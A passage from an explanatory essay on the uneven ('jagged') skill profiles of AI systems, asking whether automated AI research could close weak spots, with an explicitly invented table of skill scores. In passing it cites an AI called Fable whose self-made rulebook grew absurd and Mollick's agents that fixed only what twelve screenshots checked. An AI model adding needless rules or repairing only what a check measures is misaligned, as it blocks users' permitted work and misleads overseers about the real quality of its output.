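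Automated AI research combines all of this, and Toner acknowledged that the people who expect it to end jaggedness might be right. An AI system that could do research would look for its own weaknesses, build practice tasks and ways to score them, train a new version, and check that nothing else had become worse. It could work on thousands of skills at once, including many that no laboratory would pay people to work on. It might also find a learning method that generalises as well as people do, which would improve skills without the system having to find every weakness first.

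Each step of this loop makes an assumption. The system has to notice a weakness, and Fable didn't notice that its rulebook had become absurd. The METR result is especially relevant because an automated researcher would have to design useful tests of AI systems to find out what to fix. The system then has to score the skill, and a flawed score can make things worse, as when Mollick's agents repaired only what twelve screenshots showed. Training on one skill can also damage another, as the experiments with Qwen showed, and the system can detect this only for skills it tests. A new learning method would need scores too, since researchers would have to judge it by the skills they can measure and hope that the others also improved.

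People can supply what is missing for a while. Mollick spotted Fable's faults easily, and a company with millions of users receives many complaints. The argument from automated research is therefore very strong for weaknesses that users notice quickly and a program can score. It is weaker for judgments whose results take years to appear, because faster research doesn't shorten that wait.

### A higher floor or a narrower spread

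A gap can close in two senses. The weakest skill may improve until it is good, or the distance between the best and worst skills may shrink. The scores below are invented and show how many human standard deviations each skill is above or below the human average.

| System | Proofs | Programming | Visual puzzles | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| Every skill improves equally | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
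| Only the weakest skill improves | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The best skills improve fastest | 20 | 12 | 3 | 17 |

The lowest skill level rises in all three improved systems, but the spread between skills narrows in only one. The fall in the jaggedness index between the two Gemini models resembles the case where the spread narrows. In Gans's bridge, by contrast, adding pylons at random makes the gaps smaller without changing their typical relative sizes.

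The system in the last row is far better than the average person at everything and more uneven than the original. The jaggedness index (J) would not show this unevenness. With a limit of 3, all the system's scores count as 3, so its J is zero, while the original's is 2.16.

Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This test sets a minimum level of ability, and a system could pass it while still being far better at some skills than others. Systems could surpass people in every skill, but by different amounts. A system might prove in an hour what would take a mathematician ten years, yet write novels only slightly better than the best novelist's. If computing power were scarce, its owner might use it for proofs and keep paying people to write novels.
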